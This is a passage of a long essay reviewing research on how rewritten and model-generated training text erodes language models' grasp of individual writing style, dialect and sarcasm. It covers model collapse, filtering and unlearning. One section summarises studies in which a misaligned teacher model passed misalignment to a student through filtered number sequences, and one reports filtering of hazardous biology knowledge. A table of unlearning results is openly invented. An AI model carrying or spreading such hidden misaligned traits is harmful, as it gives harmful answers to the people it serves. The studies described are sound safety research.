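For comparison, the high-scoring pages scored 11.82 without any rewriting, and DCLM, the best of the ordinary web collections, scored 13.77. Repeated runs differed by about 0.2 to 0.5 points, so most of these gains are too large to be due to chance.

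This average has little to do with how well a model reads people, since a model trained only on maths problems still beat one trained on the best ordinary web text.

Scores fall on two of the twelve benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA. Each HellaSwag question has the start of an everyday scene and four possible endings. For example, a man kneeling by a radiator with a small key is more likely to turn a valve until water drips out than to put the radiator in his pocket. Each PIQA question has a practical goal, such as catching the drips, and two proposed ways of reaching it, such as using a bowl or a sieve. In both tests, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability.

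All four formats trailed DCLM on both tests, even with web pages mixed in. On HellaSwag, the model trained on tables scored 7.66 and the DCLM model 9.25. That gap is probably due mainly to the educational filter, because when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on the filter's high-scoring pages without rewriting them, it scored only about 7.5. They instead attribute the formats' lower scores to rewriting, which reduces the linguistic variety of natural text.

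The models trained only on rewrites are better evidence that rewriting does harm. Adding web pages to their training data raised their average scores by 0.1 to 2.0 points, mostly through better scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to). The filter can't explain the gain, because the rewrites and the added pages came from the same filtered collection. The pages contained something useful for everyday common sense that the rewrites lacked. Mixing restored only part of it, since the mixed models were still behind DCLM.

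Even a perfect score on HellaSwag and PIQA wouldn't require a model to tell Jodie's writing from Helen's.

### Adding synthetic text to ordinary web text

Other experiments found no such harm. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, the DatologyAI Team (2025) tested its own synthetic text, BeyondWeb, against several alternatives. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. The table shows models with three billion parameters, each trained on 180 billion tokens. One was trained only on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and the others on 60% RedPajama and 40% synthetic text. These scores are ordinary percentages.

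| Synthetic text added to RedPajama | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 74.6 | 44.7 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites of RedPajama | 58.6 | 73.2 | 46.2 |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 62.3 | 76.0 | 46.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 63.5 | 77.0 | 49.4 |

The question-and-answer rewrites are the fairest test of rewriting, because their source was RedPajama itself. Replacing 40% of the web text with them left the HellaSwag score unchanged, lowered PIQA slightly and raised Social IQa slightly. PIQA rose slightly in smaller models, so the drop here may be chance. BeyondWeb did much better, but the company made it from high-quality DCLM pages, so the better source may explain part of its lead.

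The Social IQa gains fit the earlier results for the phi models. They have the same limit, because a model could score higher on Social IQa while getting worse at recognizing that "How lovely" is sarcastic.

### The same paragraphs in simpler words

Velasco and Roque came closest to the ideal experiment, in which only the wording of the training text changes. They took two billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and had Llama 3.1 8B simplify them one paragraph at a time, because the model tended to summarise longer passages. If a simplified paragraph was much shorter or longer than the original, they removed both versions. They trained separate models on the original and simplified texts, at six sizes from 28 million to 500 million parameters.

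Simplification nearly halved the number of different words, from 5.23 million to 2.76 million. English doesn't have five million dictionary words, so many of the words that disappeared must have been misspellings, names or stray strings of characters. 79% of the paragraphs stayed at least 80% similar in meaning to their originals, according to an automatic measure.

After extra training on seven tests of language understanding, the two groups of models did about equally well. Without extra training, the models trained on simplified text did better on grammar, and the others did better on world knowledge and on keeping track of things through a passage. False-belief tasks also require tracking who has moved what, so training on simplified text might weaken a model's grasp of what other people know. This is a guess, because the study didn't include a false-belief task.

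The matched design makes this good evidence that a model can learn general language skills from simplified prose. It is weaker evidence about personal traces, because FineWeb-Edu had already lost most informal writing before the simplification. The simplified text was also about 15% shorter in tokens, and the models were tiny by current standards.

### Loss on human writing as a substitute measure

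None of these experiments tested author identification, trait inference or dialect. The best available substitute is loss on text that people wrote.

Consider again the two writers who choose "whilst" over "while" 90% and 10% of the time. Suppose a rewriter has changed nearly every "whilst" in the training text, and the model has learned to give the word a probability of 1%. Its loss on the rewritten text is close to zero. But half of the two writers' own choices are "whilst", and the model's average loss on all their choices is about 3.3 bits. A predictor that used only the overall frequency of each word, with no information about the writer, would have a loss of 1 bit. Measuring loss on rewritten text therefore doesn't reveal the damage.

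If only half of the training text had gone through the rewriter, the model would give "whilst" a probability of 25%, and its loss would be 1.2 bits. This may partly explain why mixing in ordinary web pages helps so much.

Style also measurably affects loss in real text. Stropkay and colleagues studied eight novelists, and for seven of them, the model trained on the novelist's own work had a significantly lower loss than the other models after only two passes through the training text.

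*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) used loss to compare natural and synthetic training text across more than 1,000 models. Training on rephrased web text alone was no faster than training on natural web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when there was a lot of data. Models trained only on textbook-style text generated from scratch had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when they had little training data. One would expect this if rewriting keeps some of the web's range of subjects and situations, while the range of text generated from scratch depends on the generator.

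The best share of synthetic text seems to depend on how researchers measure success. Kang and colleagues measured loss and found that the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Niklaus and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90% and got their best benchmark averages at 60 to 80%. The studies used different models, budgets and instructions, which could explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that benchmarks mostly test well-organised knowledge, while a model's loss depends on how well it knows the way people write. If so, a developer who tunes the mixture on benchmarks will rewrite more than is good for predicting human text.

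Loss is still only a rough guide to a model's abilities. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares repeating web text with paraphrasing it, evaluates its models mainly by their average loss on five million held-out documents. This average reflects facts, formatting and topic as well as style, so a model could lose its ability to recognise dialects with little change in the average. Higuchi and colleagues found a hidden weakness of this kind in their experiments with artificial grammars.

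A sharper measure would be how much a model gains from having already read something by the same person:

G = L(text | sample by someone else) − L(text | sample by the same writer)

L is the loss on the text when the given sample comes before it. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of the effect of the model's general knowledge. It doesn't cancel the effect of topic, so the samples would need to be on similar subjects. If training on rewrites made a model worse at picking up a writer's habits, G should fall, even if the average loss didn't. Researchers could calculate G for existing pairs of models without training new ones.

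### When the test text isn't human

Loss measures how well a model predicts people only if people wrote the test text, and a fresh sample of the web may now include AI text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, more than double the 10% that Pew's detector flagged in the July snapshot. Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that detectors miss and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which probably explains some of the difference.

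The share was also higher on sites with fewer links from other well-linked sites. It was 11.6% on the most central domains, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% on the least central, which include personal sites, local clubs and hair salons. Those least central sites are a natural place to look for ordinary people's writing. A model could therefore lower its loss on recent personal websites partly by getting better at predicting chatbot text. Researchers can avoid this by testing on pages from before late 2022.

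Chatbot text that gets into training data by accident may do more harm than deliberate rewrites, for which a developer can at least choose the source pages and instructions. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo used a detector to find generated text in FineWeb. They trained one model on data that included it, another on data without it, and a third on data with some of the human text removed. The generated text seemed to make models worse, since the model trained only on human text did better despite having less text. Chatbot prose may be poor training material in itself, or the problem may be that much of it comes from spam and advertising pages, which would be poor material whoever wrote them.

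### Attempts to put variety back

Developers know that synthetic text can be monotonous and have tried several ways to vary it. Most of these methods add variety without restoring the link between how people write and who they are.

The simplest approach is to vary the format. The DatologyAI Team found that using a range of rewriting strategies becomes critical when a model trains on trillions of tokens. It also found that only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although people mostly use language models for chat. Adding conversational text improved scores, but the benefit soon levelled off. A thousand conversations in the same voice would still count as conversational, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of differences between writers.

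The choice of generator affects how useful the text is for training. Niklaus and colleagues gave the maths instruction to two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Qwen 3 followed it perfectly, but 7,619 of 10,000 sampled outputs opened with "Problem:". In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution, yet models trained on its text performed better. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than following the format. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, which may have helped.

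Counting single words can understate this kind of repetition. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares human and machine-written texts, including Henry Adams's memoir and the "memoir" of an AI. The most common single words made up a similar share of both kinds of text, but the most common three- and four-word phrases made up a noticeably larger share of the machine-written texts.

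A developer could use several generators so that no single model's phrases dominate. But suppose five generators rewrite posts by 1,000 equally active people, and each post is assigned to a generator at random. A reader can learn at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, from the voice of a rewritten post, all of it about which generator was used. Identifying which of the 1,000 people wrote the original takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

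Persona prompts come closer to imitating the variety of real writers. The developer tells the generator who is supposed to be writing, for example a nurse from Leeds who is fed up with her landlord. The K2 Team's randomly chosen moods and writing styles are a simpler version of this. The team's compression check gives an idea of H(s), the amount of variety in a text's style s. It doesn't measure I(s; z), the information that style gives about z, a fact about the writer such as region or mood. A model needs this information to read people. If a developer draws style and mood separately at random, H(s) can be high while I(s; z) is close to zero. The generator's own habits might still link the two, for example if it gives angry texts shorter sentences.

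A generator given a full persona can keep the details consistent, so that a nurse from Leeds writes "little un" and complains about night shifts. But the text would still reflect how the generator represents nurses from Leeds, with the weaknesses models have in imitating ordinary people.

Style-preserving rewrites avoid that problem in principle, because the style comes from a real person, but in practice the instructions often ask for something else. Niklaus and colleagues describe one instruction, Guided Rewrite, as keeping the original author's voice. However, it calls the page a draft by an AI assistant and tells the model to improve it as an expert would, with better formatting and no digressions. Jodie's hope that the little one is warm enough would probably count as a digression. Another instruction does ask for the same style, but it has the model continue a page instead of rewriting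 it. Both averaged about 13.7 on the benchmarks, roughly 1.6 points less than maths problems, so a developer who goes by benchmarks has a reason to choose maths problems.

Developers can also train the rewriter to be faithful to its source. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewards a rewriter for quality, faithfulness, and how much its text helps a model on a reference set of tasks, with the third weighted three times as heavily as each of the others. Faithfulness here means preserving meaning and structure, so a rewriter could earn a high reward while giving every writer the same voice. Developers could probably add a reward for voice, since programs that match texts by author already exist, but a rewriter trained on that reward might exaggerate a few of a writer's habits and drop the rest.

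The easiest way to keep human variety is to leave some of the text unedited, and it matters which text. Niklaus and colleagues tested two versions of a mixture that was half high-scoring pages and half low-scoring pages. Turning the low-scoring pages into tutorials and leaving the high-scoring ones unedited gave the average of 13.0 mentioned earlier. Turning the high-scoring pages into tutorials instead gave 13.6. That difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and both versions scored below the 14.3 from using high-scoring pages for both halves. Combining the same tutorials with unedited DCLM text, which is much broader, also gave 14.3.

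So a developer may be able to rewrite the encyclopedic pages, which have little personal voice, and keep the forum threads as people wrote them, without lowering the model's benchmark scores much.

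## Repeated training on model output

When a developer has a model rewrite Jodie's posts and trains a new model on the result, some of her habits disappear. If the new model then writes training text for its own successor, the successor inherits that loss and can lose more of her habits. Researchers call this decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into early collapse, in which models lose rare patterns, and late collapse, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original text. Developers would notice late collapse because the text stops making sense, but they might miss early collapse because the model can still write fluent standard English.

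### How a rare form disappears

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 documents contains a dialect form such as "we've been sat", and a developer collects 10,000 documents at random. The chance that none of them contains the form is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives a general formula, (1 − p)^M, for the chance that a sample of M words or documents lacks a form with frequency p. If a model learns from such a sample and writes 10,000 documents for the next model, using each form as often, on average, as it appeared in the sample, then neither it nor any later model can produce a form that the sample lacked. A form that appeared once or twice may still be missing from the next sample. For a form expected once in the first sample, the chance that it has disappeared is 53% by the second sample and 84% by the tenth.

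New human text can bring back a lost form. If 1,000 of the 10,000 documents in each later round are new human ones, each round has about a 10% chance of including a new human-written example of that form.

| Fresh human text in each later round | Form missing from the tenth sample | Form missing in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 67% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% |
| 100% | 37% | 37% |

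Even an all-human sample of this size misses the form 37% of the time, so a half-human mixture does almost as well.

Real training sets are much larger, so this kind of loss is slow. A million documents would contain the form about 100 times, and the chance of losing it would take nearly 300 rounds to reach one half. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A village dialect with a few dozen pages online is therefore more likely to be lost by chance than northern English.

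The way models generate text can remove a form much faster. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points to settings that favour likely tokens. One common setting keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 95%. With this setting, a model that gives "sitting" a probability of 96% after "she's been" and "sat" 4% will always write "sitting". Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds against "sat" rise from 24:1 to 576:1.

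Earlier text can keep these settings from excluding a dialect form. If a message has already mentioned "the little un", a good model should give "sat" a higher probability, perhaps enough to pass the cutoff. The first dialect form in a document is probably the most vulnerable, because no earlier dialect has raised its probability.

Models also fit their training text imperfectly. For example, a small network might mix two neighbouring dialects into a blend that nobody speaks. More text wouldn't fix this, because the network would still be too small, and a model trained on its output would learn the blend as if it were a real dialect.

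### The first demonstrations

Shumailov and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. When models were trained only on generated text, their perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

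The decline was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original data. But those models also trained for twice as many passes, so the human text may not explain all of the difference. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This is a severe form of the truncation described above, so ordinary chatbot text would probably lose rare forms more slowly.

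*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured variety directly over six rounds of training, using a slightly larger model and three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. Variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning fell over the rounds, most in tasks that call for creativity. A news summary has to follow its article, which limits drift and gives the model less room to repeat its most common phrases than a story does.

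### Why more training may not help

Larger models trained on more text usually acquire rarer skills. Dohmatob and colleagues show how synthetic text can stop this. In their simplest model, patterns follow a steep ranking, with the i-th most common pattern occurring in proportion to 1/i^β. A learner can answer a test question only if it has seen that pattern in training. If the synthetic text contains only the k most common patterns, the error after T training examples is roughly

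E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

More examples shrink the first term but not the second. With β = 2 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, each term is 1% at 10,000 examples. At a million, the first falls to 0.1%, but the total error stays just above 1% because the missing patterns never appear in the training data. If one of those patterns is a dialect form, a developer can't recover it by training on more of the same data.

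Dohmatob and colleagues found the same levelling-off in a network trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When they trained it on another model's answers, it did not learn some of the divisors that it learned from correct data. Experiments with Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text also supported the theory.

Adding any share of real data eventually ends the plateau, but a small share takes a long time. In the example above, 1% real data would end it after about a million examples. This result assumes each question has one right answer. The effect is weaker when several answers are possible, as they nearly always are when a model predicts someone's next word.

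### Keeping the original text

The strongest reply to these warnings is that developers keep old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained sequences of small language models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters. Error on held-out text rose when each model's output replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the original text and added each model's output to it. Data size didn't explain the difference, because performance still declined when they replaced the old data with equally large sets of purely synthetic text.

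They also proved that keeping all the data limits the error in a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to data. If synthetic data replace the original, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If all data accumulate, round i adds an error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

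Rare details may be lost even when the average error stays bounded. In the same study, image models trained on an accumulating set of face pictures still produced faces that differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. The language experiments can't show what happens to human quirks, because their original text, TinyStories, was itself machine-written.

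Accumulation also dilutes a rare form if models don't write it. Suppose a developer keeps the original human text and adds nine synthetic batches, each the same size as the original. A form that was in 1 of 10,000 documents is now in 1 of 100,000. The original examples are still in the pool, but a filter or random sample is more likely to leave too few to learn from.

Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is safe. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, estimate the maximum amount of synthetic data that can be mixed with real data while still avoiding collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a count of eight definitions.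 Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model safe if its error stays bounded, but a model could meet that standard and still lose every rare dialect.

### Results from larger models

Guo, Wu and Yiu also ran ten generations of training with two models of about seven billion parameters. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. They then measured the variety of 50 grammatical constructions in the output of one of the two models. The rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

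Constructions that depend on the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared first. They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for constructions that depend only on grammar. Irregular verb forms fell by 43% without filtering, but by only 15% when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions.

Liu (2026) trained five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on their own output for ten rounds, and found in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* that some language features became more common while others disappeared. These are the changes for GPT-2, the smallest model.

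| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em-dashes | +29% |
| Passive verbs | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Standard measures of complexity, such as the depth of sentence structure, rose at the same time, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the writing was getting richer.

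Liu argues that features needing more layers of grammar decline fastest, and that rarity matters much less. But exclamation marks nearly vanished, even though they need no grammar. A simpler description is that the text became less like conversation and more like an essay. This shift would remove much of Jodie's style, including her double exclamation marks, even though none of it is rare in ordinary messages. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that common constructions survived longer, so the importance of rarity is still disputed.

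Using several generators seems to reduce the damage. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to everyday questions, written either by one Llama model or by models from several companies. At both sizes, the models trained on several sources predicted human answers better than those trained on one. The study covered only one round of training, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts. It also found that human vocabulary grew much faster with the amount of text than any generator's did.

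The models in these studies were realistic in size, but the training was not. The studies started from models already pretrained on human text, and the repeated rounds used far less text than pretraining does. Small samples exaggerate the losses that occur by chance, while starting from a pretrained model probably hides some of the damage.

### What models add to the text

Synthetic text also carries traces of the model that wrote it, sometimes where readers wouldn't look for them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.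 They call the effect subliminal learning, and first reported it in 2025.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way. A teacher trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A student trained on this teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

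The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues use a proof to explain how it can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same design and internal numbers, and training moves the teacher's numbers a small step in some direction. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any text, its numbers move partly in that direction or, rarely, at right angles to it, but never against it. This isn't guaranteed when the student has a different starting point, and in most of the experiments with mismatched models the preference didn't transfer.

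Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models using LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and mostly depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student model named the wolf in 50% of answers with the original instructions but only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. "Artifact" may be too strong a word for the effect in general, since Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small image classifier, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

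A developer who pretrains a new model from scratch on another company's text therefore has little reason to expect subliminal learning. But any model can learn visible habits from the words themselves, which is probably why Kimi K3's writing resembles Claude's. If a few models write most of a training set, their habits may replace those of millions of people. Training would still reward a model for working out who wrote a text, but the author would usually be one of those few models.

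### Which abilities lie in the tail

These experiments measured what models write and how well they predict text. None tested whether a model could still name authors, infer traits, or understand dialect and sarcasm after repeated training. Any effect on those abilities is an inference, which is stronger for some than for others.

The ability to identify ordinary people from their writing style is probably the most likely to be lost. A forum user's 500 comments are a tiny part of the web, and a model generating training text would not ordinarily write new ones under that username. If synthetic text replaced the forum's posts in the training data, the link between the username and the style would disappear in a single round. The ability to identify famous novelists is less likely to be lost because people and models keep discussing and quoting them.

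The ability to write in dialect is the next most likely to decline. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) argues that the words and constructions that make a dialect distinctive are often the low-probability ones that repeated training removes. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which discusses the Hakka language, treats such findings as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as proof that minority languages are declining. Later models could lose a widely spoken dialect's rarer constructions and keep its best-known ones, making their version of it closer to a caricature.

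Some personal traces are common, such as the "As we know" that was a clue to a learner's native language. Repeated training could keep the phrase but break its connection with the writer's other habits. Riis found something like this in a much simpler kind of model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The longer context that made a phrase likely tends to disappear first, while the individual words survive. The text stays fluent but becomes more generic. If language models behave the same way, native-language inference could weaken before any telltale phrase had disappeared.

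Everyday social norms and simple reasoning about beliefs are probably much safer, because people state them often and in many different words. Sarcasm is harder to classify. Rhetorical questions were among the first constructions the models stopped writing, but a model that no longer writes them may still understand them from its original pretraining. A new model pretrained only on that model's output would have few examples from which to learn what Helen meant.

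## Whether a missing ability is gone or only hidden

A new model may fail to infer a writer's native language from an English essay even though the old model could. If the new model never learned the ability, only more training can supply it. If post-training taught the model not to guess, rewording the question may be enough to get an answer.

### Four ways to lack an ability

Incidental unlearning happens when a new model lacks an ability, or has a weaker version of it, because the developer changed the training data for another reason, such as to improve maths scores. The data change must have caused the loss, so D, the score gap between matched models, must be above zero. The word "unlearning" is loose here, because a new model starts from random numbers and never had the ability, so the loss is only across the developer's series of models.

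Three other cases can look the same from outside:

- Deliberate unlearning: the developer trains a finished model to forget something, for example by scrambling its internal activity on texts about that subject.
- Never having learned: the model would have lacked the ability with the original text too, perhaps because it is too small or because speakers of that language have written too little English online. D is then zero.
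- Declining to answer: post-training has made the model unlikely to state its guess. *Truesight* suggests that models may have learned from human feedback that announcing people's demographics is rude.

### Telling the cases apart

Forced-choice questions and answer probabilities can test a model that would otherwise decline to guess. A linear probe checks whether the model's internal activations still separate the writers' native languages. Labelled writing samples in the prompt supply missing knowledge, so the model only has to match writing habits. Training the model briefly on labelled essays shows how quickly the ability appears.

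The results below are invented. Each model chooses among six native languages, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The comparison model in the last row was trained on the original text and was not trained to forget or decline.

| Test | Declines to answer | Deliberate unlearning | Incidental unlearning | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| Forced choice, using answer probabilities | 81% | 20% | 22% | 21% |
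| Probe of internal activations | 83% | 55% | 25% | 24% |
| Forced choice with samples in the prompt | 84% | 31% | 43% | 42% |
| Forced choice after brief further training | 83% | 76% | 35% | 34% |
| Comparison model, forced choice | 81% | 81% | 81% | 21% |

The model that declines is easy to identify because it scores 81% when forced to choose. After deliberate unlearning, the model fails the forced choice, but the probe still recovers much of the information, and a little further training restores most of the ability. Incidental unlearning and never having learned give nearly the same results on every test of the model itself, because in both cases training never produced the ability. Telling them apart requires the comparison model, which outsiders can rarely train.

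Adding samples to the prompt raises the incidentally unlearned model's score from 22% to 43%. The model can evidently still match habits of phrasing, so part of what it lacks is knowledge of particular groups. If the score had stayed at 22%, the model would probably lack that skill too.

Some evidence supports the contrast in further training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained some models on text with medicine removed and applied an unlearning method to others that had learned medicine. When they then trained all of them on medical text, the unlearned models' loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model pretrained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary one. A model pretrained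 without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much, so the speed of recovery doesn't always show clearly whether an ability is gone or only hidden.

Rathi and Radford also found a reason to be careful with probes. In models that had seen hardly any medicine, a probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in ordinary models. It did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers think the models with little medical training were separating familiar from unfamiliar text. A probe might likewise separate dialect from standard English in a model that knows nothing about the dialect, so it should be tested on telling one dialect from another.

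### A gap that further training didn't quickly close

The best evidence that filtering can leave a lasting gap comes from a study of dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that could have harmful uses. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same total.

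The researchers tested the models on harmless questions related to the removed subject. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

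The gap left by filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier methods of deliberate suppression had withstood. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the deliberate suppression used for comparison, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. However, 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it is not a large amount in absolute terms. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation of this result, because how fast a model relearns also depends on properties other than the information it contains.

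O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. So the models lacked the facts but could still understand a biology text, much as a model that has never seen Jodie's posts might still match two samples of them.

### Whether reading style would behave like biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise knowledge from a small set of documents, and badly on general tendencies such as toxicity, where filters have had mixed results. Reading style involves both specific knowledge and a general skill. Knowing Jodie's username or the vocabulary of Mainz is like the biology knowledge, because it comes from a few documents and a model that never saw them can't work it out from the rest. But almost any human text can teach some of the general skill of inferring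 things about a writer. Removing 8% of documents would hardly affect that skill, but rewriting nearly all of them in one voice might weaken it.

Experiments on medicine, a much broader subject than O'Brien's, suggest that large models cannot fill such gaps by themselves. Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on everyone's style, which is a broader subject still.

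A model might also handle a missing style worse than a missing subject. Rathi and Radford could easily train their filtered models to decline medical questions because medical words were unfamiliar to the models. They argue that toxic text is harder to recognise without examples because it mostly consists of ordinary words in a toxic context. The same is true of sarcasm. "How lovely" would be familiar to a model that had never seen it written in anger, so the model would have no sign that it was missing something.

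### How little text may be enough

Filters and rewriters always leave some human text behind, and a model can learn a lot from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 could produce basic French after training on English documents, a few of which contained a French phrase or two. In their own experiments, removing whole medical documents set the largest model back by a factor of only about 30 in computing power, while removing individual tokens set it back by a factor of 7,000. Much of the difference is probably due to medical sentences in documents about other things. An educational filter would leave similar remnants of personal writing, such as a tenant's angry message quoted in a news story.

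Renduchintala and Bhatia (April 2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, directly measured the effect of small amounts of relevant training text. They trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text and selected nine grammatical patterns on which it did worse than chance. The test is whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. For example, English speakers accept "It's herself that Helen blames" but not "It's herself that blames Helen". For each pattern, they trained new models on the same corpus with up to 1% of it replaced by model-written text containing the pattern. At 1%, the replacement text included about 3,000 relevant sentences.

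The table gives the accuracy for three of the nine patterns, with invented examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Example of the pattern | Original corpus | 0.01% replaced | 1% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself that Helen blames" | 37.2% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| "Only tenants who Jodie knows ever complain" | 20.9% | 41.9% | 69.4% |
| "The tenants who met Helen blamed themselves" | 49.0% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

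Accuracy rose for eight of the nine patterns at the 1% level, though two of the eight stayed below chance. Untargeted synthetic text brought no comparable gains. For the first pattern in the table, about 30 examples, or 0.01% of the corpus, were nearly enough. However, the model made 20 passes through the corpus, which amounts to about 600 exposures to those examples, and developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. The third pattern stayed below chance at every dose, perhaps because "Helen" is so close to "themselves".

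Habitual "be" is also a grammatical pattern, so a model could probably learn it from a modest remnant of genuine dialect. If the remnant is random rather than chosen to include a particular trait, whether it is enough depends on how many people share that trait. Suppose a developer keeps a random 1% of a 22-trillion-token corpus as people wrote it, in posts of 200 tokens each. That is 1.1 billion posts, and a dialect form found in one post in 10,000 would appear about 110,000 times. Someone who had written 500 posts would have about five left, and Claude Fable 5.2 was much worse at naming occasional Reddit users than prolific ones. A small remnant could therefore preserve the general skill and the larger dialects but be far too little for naming most individuals.

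### What post-training hides

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows how much of what pretraining taught can stop showing in its answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two such versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 200 questions with ten answers each. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.6. The groups depend on shared word pairs, so some of the base model's variety may be only in wording, but wording is what matters for style. The effect isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that training on example answers can correct either too little or too much variety.

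Training on human preferences has a more systematic effect. People compare answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. In theory, the best result for this kind of training is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

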